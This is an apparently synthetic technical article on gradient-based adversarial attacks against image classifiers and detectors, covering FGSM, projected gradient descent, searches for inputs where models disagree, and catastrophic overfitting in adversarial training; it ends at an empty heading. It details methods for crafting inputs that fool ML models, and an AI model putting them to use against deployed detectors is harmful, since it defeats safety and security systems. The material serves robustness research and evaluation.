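# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and the search for inputs on which models disagree

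## How a search for adversarial inputs is set up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a photograph of a pig with added noise too faint for a person to notice, which an image classifier labels an airliner. Random noise only occasionally has this effect. The change has to point in a particular direction, which an attacker can usually compute from the network itself, with the same calculus used to train it. A similar method finds inputs on which two models' outputs differ.

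Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable.

### The classifier and its input gradient

A classifier computes its output from an input x and the weights θ it learned in training. For an image, x is a list of pixel intensities, here on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0,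 the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is the first class.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly such an output fits the correct label. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 1.41 if the second is.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights. Mądry and colleagues describe an attack as holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input instead, usually to raise the loss. Both get the derivatives they need from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the loss. The first step gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For cross-entropy, this is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. In the example, with the first class correct, the derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Backpropagation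 then works back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's weights and the slopes of its activation functions. Training uses the derivatives for the weights computed along the way, while an attack continues the calculation back to the pixels.

For a small network one can write the whole result on a line. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the work itself dates from 2013), take a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1:

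∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from input component i to hidden unit k, hₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the final output. The factors g(1 − g) and hₖ(1 − hₖ) are the slopes of the S-shaped activation functions. A small change in xᵢ affects the output through every hidden unit, so the formula sums the units' contributions.

The input gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per component. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 3,072 components, and a single backward pass computes the derivatives for all of them. Nudging each component in turn and rerunning the network would take thousands of runs. For a small change δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each component of δ times the corresponding derivative. This estimate gets worse as δ grows, so many attacks take a short step, recompute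 the gradient and step again.

All this assumes white-box access, in which the attacker knows the weights and can compute exact gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly to include knowledge of the training data and training settings. It contrasts this with black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send queries and see outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access. Biggio and Roli defend the assumption as a worst case for a security test, and Carlini and Wagner add that an attacker with only query access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the original model.

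### Measuring the change

Most attacks on images measure the size of the change δ with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single component. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. If one component of a CIFAR-10 image goes from 0 to 1 and the rest don't change, both norms equal 1. If all 3,072 components change by 0.03, the L-infinity norm is 0.03 but the L2 norm is about 1.7.

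The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the stated norm. A common budget for L-infinity attacks is 8/255. The denominator is 255 because image files usually store each component as a whole number from 0 to 255, which makes 1/255 the smallest step they can record. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that anything finer is lost. With ε = 8/255, a grey pixel stored as 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A pixel at 250 may fall to 242 but rise only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image.

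That leaves at most 17 stored values per component. Across 3,072 components, this allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images around one photograph. These are too many to try one by one, so the search needs a gradient.

Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this but use them, largely because earlier work did. Rotating a picture by a few degrees hardly alters it for a human viewer but changes most of its pixels, some of them by a lot, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 would rule out the rotation.

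### Two papers and two problems

According to NIST, two groups independently discovered in 2013 that gradient optimisation finds adversarial examples. The groups set up the problem differently, and both versions are still in use.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), worked on deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They wanted the image nearest to a given photograph, in L2 distance, to which the network would give a wrong label of their choosing. Stated that way the problem is very hard to solve, since a label stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, and so offers no slope to follow. As Carlini and Wagner recount, Szegedy's group therefore minimised a smooth stand-in:

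c · ‖x′ − x‖² + loss(x′, chosen label)

with every pixel of x′ kept between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the price of distance. The group solved the problem for a series of values of c, using a standard gradient-based optimiser called L-BFGS, and searched for the value that gave the nearest image with the chosen label. On some datasets, Goodfellow and colleagues report, the eye could not tell the results from the originals. More surprisingly, the same altered image often fooled networks with other architectures, or networks trained on other subsets of the data.

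Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, worked mainly with a detector of malicious PDF files that gives each file a score and flags it if the score is positive. They set a maximum distance from the original file and lowered the score as far as they could within that distance. They didn't stop as soon as the file fell below the threshold, because the defender could then catch it by lowering the threshold a little.

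*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares 102 attack implementations, sorts gradient attacks into the same two families. Every attack involves two quantities, the loss and the size of the change to the input, and the families differ in which one they fix.

- **Fixed budget:** find the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, where y is the correct label.
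- **Minimum distance:** find the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the label of x + δ is wrong.

The usual result of a fixed-budget attack is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Minimum distances give more information. For example, if an attack on five images finds L-infinity distances of 0 (already misclassified), 0.004, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, accuracy is 80% without any attack and 40% at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The same list gives the accuracy at any other budget. A fixed-budget attack can also produce such a list if one repeats it with different values of ε to find the smallest that works for each image. Cinà and colleagues did this to compare the two families on equal terms.

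Gradient-based attacks can overestimate a model's robustness. The loss of a deep network, as a function of its input, has many local peaks, and a gradient search can stop on a low one. An adversarial example proves that the model fails at a given distance from the original input, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model is safe at that distance. Robust accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can put that bound far too high.

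### Targeted and untargeted search

Szegedy's search was targeted, meaning that it sought one particular wrong label by lowering the loss for that label. An untargeted search accepts any wrong label and raises the loss for the correct one.

Targeted search is harder than untargeted search, and its difficulty depends on the target class. Carlini and Wagner therefore report separate results for a randomly chosen target class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. They also note that one can build an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack for each wrong class and keeping the successful result closest to the original input.

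In the security literature, "targeted" can also mean aimed at particular samples, such as those of one user. Biggio and Roli use the word this way and call an attack that seeks a chosen wrong label "error-specific". Here, "targeted" always refers to the label.

### Four choices

Setting up a search for adversarial inputs requires choosing an objective, a feasible set, an update rule and an oracle.

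The **objective** is the quantity the search tries to raise or lower. Cross-entropy is the obvious choice, but when the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the derivatives above with respect to the logits are all close to 0. The gradient then nearly vanishes, even though adversarial examples may lie close by. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, had this problem with networks whose median confidence was near 1, so they rescaled the softmax to bring the median down to 0.95. Other attacks use differences between logits instead of probabilities.

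The **feasible set** contains all the inputs that the search may return. For images, it usually consists of every input that has valid pixel values and lies within distance ε of the seed input, where the search starts. Other kinds of data have different constraints. For example, an attacker can add content to a malicious PDF, but removing content is not feasible.

The **update rule** determines how the gradient is used to change the input. It may use the gradient's full values or only their signs, and it may take one step or hundreds. If a step leaves the feasible set, the rule may move the input back into it.

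The **oracle** is whatever decides that an output is wrong. In most attacks it is the label of the seed input, on the assumption that so small a change cannot have altered the right answer. The first three searches described so far fill in the four choices like this:

| | Objective | Feasible set | Update rule | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Distance plus loss for the chosen label, lowered | Any valid image | L-BFGS, repeated for several values of c | Label of the seed image |
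| Biggio and colleagues | Detector's score, lowered | Within a maximum distance of the seed | Gradient steps of fixed length, pulled back to the boundary if they cross it | Known class of the seed |
| Tanay and colleagues | Probability of the chosen label, raised | Any valid image | Gradient steps of fixed length until the probability reaches 0.95 | Label of the seed image |

The assumption behind the oracle can fail. When Tanay and colleagues attacked a fairly robust network trained on photographs of house numbers, the median change had an L2 norm of 1.5. Some of the altered digits looked like the target digit, so it would be wrong to count those outputs as errors.

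### Searching for disagreement

A disagreement input is an input on which two or more models built for the same task give clearly different outputs. To search for one, replace the loss with a measure of the difference between the models. For two classifiers f and g, and some class c, the objective might be

D(x) = f_c(x) − g_c(x)

the gap between the probabilities that they give to that class. Its input gradient is the gradient of f_c minus the gradient of g_c, so each step costs one backward pass through each model. The correct label y, which the loss needed, appears nowhere. The other model has taken over as oracle, and if the task has one right answer, two different answers can't both be right.

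Tanay and colleagues built a pair of models that show what such a search can add to an ordinary test. They began with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s by the sign of a score w·x. They then added to its weights a multiple k of a direction u in which natural images of digits hardly vary, because it lies in the blank margin of the picture. On natural images u·x is practically zero, so the two scores coincide and no amount of testing on ordinary digits would tell the models apart. The error rate on the test set stayed at 2.0% for k anywhere from 0 to 100.

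The difference between the two models' scores is k(u·x). Its gradient is ku, which points along the hidden direction, so moving an image along or against this gradient immediately separates the scores. If both models score an image at 3, and u has length 1 and is perpendicular to w, then moving the image a distance a against u leaves the first model's score at 3 and lowers the second's to 3 − ka. With k = 100, the models give different labels once a exceeds 0.03.

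If the objective is the squared difference between the models' outputs, its gradient contains that difference as a factor and is zero wherever the models agree exactly. A search that starts at such a point never moves, so it needs either the signed difference as its objective or a random perturbation at the start.

Dropping the label also loosens the feasible set. An attack has to stay near its seed so that the seed's label still applies. A disagreement search doesn't need that label, so its designer can allow inputs at any distance from a seed, provided that the task still has a right answer for them. Two digit classifiers will often differ on an image of pure static, but static isn't a digit, so neither has misclassified one.

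## The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy's search ran an optimiser on every image, which was too slow for routine use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step that needs one forward and one backward pass. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a fixed-budget attack under the L-infinity norm that raises or lowers nearly every pixel by exactly ε. They used it to argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and also trained networks on the altered images. Later work has challenged the linearity argument and found a serious flaw in one-step training.

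### Deriving the step

Let J(x) be the loss for the correct label and g its input gradient. The linear estimate for a small change η is then

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

FGSM treats this approximation as exact and looks for the η that makes the right-hand side largest while no component of η exceeds ε in size. Only the sum depends on η. The L-infinity norm limits each component separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative it is −ε. Together these give

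η = ε · sign(g)

with a predicted rise in the loss of ε · Σᵢ|gᵢ|. The size of each derivative drops out. A pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative, because moving it uses up none of the other pixels' budget. Afterwards the attacker clips the result to valid pixel values.

Under an L2 budget the components do share one allowance, and the best step is proportional to the gradient itself:

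η = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The predicted rise is then ε‖g‖₂. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) uses this version for training.

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted rise in the loss of 0.062. An L2 step of the same Euclidean length, 0.173, is about (0.170, −0.034, 0.007). Its predicted rise is larger, at 0.088, but its first component exceeds the L-infinity limit of 0.1.

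The derivation works for any objective with an input gradient, such as the gap between two models' outputs. To lower an objective, as in a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

### How small changes add up

For a linear classifier with score w·x, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the sign step is exactly optimal for a given ε. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the step changes the score by εmn.

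Suppose the input is a 28-by-28 image (784 pixels), every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and ε = 0.1. Changing one pixel by ε moves the score by only 0.005, but changing every pixel by ε in the right direction moves it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, a score of 2 means 88% confidence in the correct class. The attack lowers that score to −1.92 and the confidence to 13%.

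Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each pixel moves by 0.1 up or down at random, the 784 contributions of ±0.005 mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, so the sign step's effect is 28 times as large as that of typical random noise. For n input values with weights of equal size, the ratio is √n, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

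Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, whereas earlier researchers had suspected the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They pointed out that designers choose components such as rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

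### The 2014 experiments

Most of their tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The hidden units in the maxout networks discussed below output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
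| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

Without an attack, the logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% and the maxout network 0.94%. The budget of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 now common for colour images. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget isn't directly comparable with 8/255 because they rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

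Their best-known example used a much smaller perturbation. GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, labelled a picture a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

They then trained the maxout network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean and attacked images:

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(g))

Adversarial training, which recomputed the attacked images as the weights changed, reduced error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error rate of 1.14% without adversarial training. With adversarial training, and with error on attacked validation images used to decide when to stop, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs.

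Adversarial training cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, as the cancellation in the linear example would suggest. The error was 86.2% with noise of ±ε on each pixel and 90.4% with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

The 17.9% figure comes from testing the network against the same one-step attack it had trained on. It is weak evidence of how the network would perform against stronger attacks, which turned out to matter a great deal.

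### Is linearity the cause?

A successful linear step shows that the loss rises in that direction, but this could happen with many kinds of function. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore also moved an image steadily along the sign direction. They found wrong labels over long unbroken stretches, whereas if adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, the wrong labels would appear at isolated points.

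"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses the linear account to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both got an attacked digit wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear because its units respond only near particular points. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 87.9% when the attack used only one member's gradient, so averaging didn't remove the problem. Such transfer hinders a search for disagreement, because an input that fools two models in the same way reveals no difference between them.

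Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the linear explanation. Their first objection is that adding pixels increases the score w·x as well as the attack's effect on it, so the attack becomes no stronger relative to the score. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making the classifier get 99% of the digits wrong took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly over all the pixels, either change is about 0.16 per pixel.

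This test is less decisive than it looks, because enlarging an image by interpolation mostly repeats information from neighbouring pixels, so the score grows in proportion to n. If the extra inputs were independent and averaged zero, the score would typically grow only with √n, and the attack's effect would grow relative to it.

They also built two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. To change its answer, an attacker must push the right half past mid-grey, and a person would then change their answer too. The example shows that not every linear classifier is vulnerable. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues, who claimed only that a linear classifier can be vulnerable if its input has enough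 dimensions. But it also shows that vulnerability depends on the distance between the classes, relative to the largest perturbation allowed, as well as on dimension.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. The data barely constrain a decision boundary in directions where natural images hardly vary, so the boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data without affecting test accuracy, as in the pair of digit classifiers that differed only along a hidden direction. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (little penalty on large weights) let the boundary tilt strongly. Strong regularisation brought it close to the boundary that separates the two class averages, and fooling the classifier then required large, visible changes. On this view, the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting.

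A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, so counting the regions along a path is a more direct test of linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM example lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does rule out strict linearity, but a count of regions can't show that a linear estimate is poor, because the slope may barely change from one region to the next.

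In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data, which they call non-robust features. These patterns really do predict the label, but people can't recognise them and small changes can reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them, and an attack works by altering them.

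*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts two experiments that support this. In one, networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary images well, so the adversarial changes must have carried usable information about the classes. In the other, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training images, which made the networks harder to attack but less accurate. On this account, attacks also transfer between networks because different networks can learn the same features from the same kind of data.

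The replies mostly concern the word "features". *The Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether such patterns are real properties of the world or artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the data alone, and re-examines their theory across different training methods.

These accounts are partly compatible. The product εmn explains how a tiny change to each pixel can have a large effect when a network gives weight to many pixels, but not why training produces those weights. Boundary tilting and non-robust features both offer a reason, but they lead to different predictions about accuracy. Undoing a tilt in a direction where the data hardly vary should not reduce accuracy, whereas giving up predictive features should. The loss of accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues observed favours non-robust features. On MNIST, however,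 adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on clean digits, so it doesn't always reduce accuracy.

### Where a single step falls short

FGSM is guaranteed to find the most damaging change only if the gradient is constant throughout the feasible set. If the loss curves, the step can overshoot. Suppose shifting one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 20δ², and ε = 0.1. The loss peaks at a shift of 0.025, but because the slope at the start is positive, FGSM moves the pixel by the full 0.1, where the loss is 0.1 lower than at the start.

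If we ignore clipping, every sign step also ends at a corner of the box of allowed changes. This restriction had little effect when Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with an iterated (multi-step) attack. Robust accuracy was 50.5% without the restriction and 50.6% when they forced the final change onto a corner. The difficulty is finding a good corner among 2³⁰⁷² of them with a single gradient.

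### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst input within the budget around each training image:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attack has to approximate the inner maximum for every image in every pass. Seven steps make training roughly seven times as slow as ordinary training, while one step about doubles the training time. In the L2 experiments of Goodwin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training took 9.1 hours with seven steps, 2.9 hours with one, and 1.2 hours with no attack.

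One-step training under the L-infinity norm can fail suddenly, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step attack. After plain FGSM training, the network classified 85% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Starting each step from a random point in the box raised robust accuracy to 44%. Lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to zero again. Seven-step training reached 51% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

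Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse during training. Around the 23rd pass through the training data (epoch), accuracy under the iterated attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, which is 1 if the loss is linear there. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss had become so curved around each image that the one-step attack no longer found the inputs the network misclassified. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attack although adversarial examples still exist.

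The same collapse occurred even in a network with a single layer of four filters, so depth isn't necessary for it. One of the filters turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, the cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

They also argued that the random start helps only because it makes the average change shorter, which keeps the linear estimate more accurate. When they stopped both runs early, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% against 45.6%). But length can't be the whole explanation, because *SORA* (2026) describes a later method that makes longer changes and still resists the collapse better than plain FGSM. This method uses larger random noise and doesn't clip the result, and with noise of up to 2ε its changes are about one and a half times as long as plain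 FGSM's.

An ordinary random start does not permanently prevent the collapse either. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, the random start worked up to ε = 9/255 and failed completely at 10/255. Their own method, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point differ in direction. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone.

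### Cheaper remedies

In a December 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin describes a penalty that takes less computation. Lin calls training images for which the sign step *lowers* the loss, like the overshooting pixel above, abnormal adversarial examples. At ε = 16/255, a few existed before the collapse. Their number rose 19-fold in the epoch when the collapse began and reached about 66 times the level before the collapse in the next epoch. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

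Lin's method penalises the number of these examples, the fall in their loss, and any change in their logits beyond that seen in normal examples. Only the penalty on logits partly prevented the collapse when used alone. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, at the same budget as in training.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
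|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
| The same with Lin's penalty | 46.1% | 32.2% | 23.9% | 10.6% | 11.2 |
| One step, larger random noise | 47.9% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 8.3% | 11.0 |
| The same with Lin's penalty | 48.3% | 36.5% | 28.2% | 13.0% | 11.2 |
| GradAlign | 47.8% | 34.9% | 27.9% | 11.5% | 36.1 |
| Ten steps (twenty at 32/255) | 50.7% | 38.6% | 29.3% | 16.1% | 59.1 |

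The penalty makes the ordinary random start work at the three larger budgets and adds almost no time. It helps the version with larger noise much less until the budget reaches 32/255, where the resulting network classifies only 27% of *clean* images correctly. Lin also tuned the penalty's strength separately for each budget.

Newer results raise doubts about how well Lin's penalty generalizes. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of stronger attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, one-step training with the larger noise reached 18.8%. Adding Lin's penalty gave a mean of 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others didn't.

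Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the network. Lin found that the early layers change first and come to depend on a few large weights that protect only against the one-step attack. Removing large weights from those layers restored some robustness. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the collapse as the forgetting of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, with the network overfitting to the attack's perturbation as if it were a trigger.

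Pan's explanation is based on the path the weights take during training. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches and found that robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss changes so little, training does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones.

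The remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. The combination reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, matching the best multi-step method in the comparison, and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, where that method reached 19.8%. A run took about an hour, compared with two for multi-step training.

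The reset has had little testing. It never triggered on Tiny-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it triggered in one run out of four. None of those four runs collapsed, but Pan calculates that a sample this small is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also can't make plain FGSM training work, because the running average eventually drifts along with the weights in that setting.

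## Projected gradient descent

FGSM can overshoot because it relies on a single gradient, the one at the original input. The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio called this the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues added a random starting point, trained networks against the resulting attack, and argued that networks that resist it should also resist every other attack that relies on gradients. Their version is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. PGD is still the default attack for adversarial training, according to *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025).

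### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues started from the unaltered image and moved every pixel value by 1/255 per step, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. After each step they clipped the pixel values to stay within the budget ε of the originals and within the valid range. As a rule of thumb, they set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε counted in units of 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore gets 10 steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its allowed range.

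They compared the attacks on Inception v3, a photograph classifier, using 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but raising the budget as far as 32/255 hardly lowered it further. At budgets below 48/255, the iterated attack reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, and its finer changes left the pictures recognisable. The paper's title refers to another experiment, in which the team printed altered images and photographed the prints with a phone, and many of them still fooled the classifier.

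### The loop

Under an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows.

1. **Random start.** Add a random number between −ε and ε to each component of the original input, and clip the result to valid values.
2. **Gradient step.** Compute the input gradient at the current point, and move each component by a fixed amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. **Projection.** If a component is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest value within the budget.
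4. **Clipping.** Move any invalid pixel value back to 0 or 1.
5. **Repetition.** Go through steps 2 to 4 K times.
6. **Restarts.** Begin again from a new random point, as often as the computing budget allows, and keep the most damaging result.

As a formula, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π returns the nearest point in the feasible set. Under the L-infinity norm, both limits apply to each pixel separately, so *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) treats projection and clipping as one operation.

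Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10, α = 0.06 and no random start. Two upward steps bring it to 0.56 and then 0.62. The budget allows only 0.40 to 0.60, so projection returns it to 0.60. By the third step the other pixels have moved too, which may have reversed the sign of this pixel's derivative. If so, the pixel drops to 0.54. FGSM takes only one step, so it would have left the pixel at 0.60.

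Under an L2 budget, projection scales down the whole change if its length exceeds the budget. With a budget of 0.5, a change of (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1, becomes (0.3, 0.4).

PGD does much better on the earlier overshooting example, in which shifting a pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 20δ². Starting from zero with steps of 0.01, it reaches 0.03 after three steps and then alternates between 0.02 and 0.03. Both points raise the loss by 0.012, close to the maximum gain of 0.0125 at δ = 0.025, which PGD never reaches. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation* notes that sign steps of fixed length can fail to converge even on convex problems, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) contrasts them with later attacks that adjust the step automatically.

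In a search for disagreement based on a squared difference, the random start also supplies the initial perturbation that such a search needs.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A pixel can change by at most the step size α times the number of steps K. After a random start, it may need to change by 2ε, the full width of its allowed range. Goodwin and colleagues set α to 2.5ε/K, which allows a total change of 2.5ε.

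PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its steps add up to less than the budget. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small network that detects phishing links, using budgets up to 0.30. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move no feature by more than 0.10, a third of the largest budget. Averaged over the budgets, the network's accuracy was 72.5% under PGD and 61.0% under FGSM, which always uses the full budget. They varied the step size and confirmed that it was the reason PGD was weaker.

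Random restarts can help when a search gets stuck at a low local maximum of the loss, where extra steps from the same start may not free it. If one random start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, a single start will almost always fail, 1,000 starts will find one 63% of the time, and 10,000 will find one practically always.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found networks that needed about this many restarts. They tested logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, two defences that penalise the logits during training and need little computation, alongside PGD-based adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.3.

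| PGD settings | Logit squeezing | Clean logit pairing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 70.6% | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 39.0% | 29.1% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 4.1% | 88.0% |

The first row uses the usual MNIST settings of the time. They made logit squeezing look like a useful defence, although nearly every digit had an adversarial example within the budget. Adversarial training lost only about seven points.

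In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) recommend tuning the step size and objective with a single start, then using the remaining computing time for restarts. They found that a popular choice, sign steps of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal for every dataset and model they had tried over the previous year.

They also describe a case in which the choice of objective matters more than the number of restarts, using a linear classifier with one input and three classes. Moving the input to the right raises the score of one wrong class, but never enough to change the label within the budget. Moving it to the left raises the score of the other wrong class until the label changes. If the objective is the highest wrong score minus the correct one, a search that starts on the right-hand side moves to the right-hand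 edge and fails. Two random starts therefore succeed 75% of the time, while running one search for each wrong class always succeeds.

### The min-max problem

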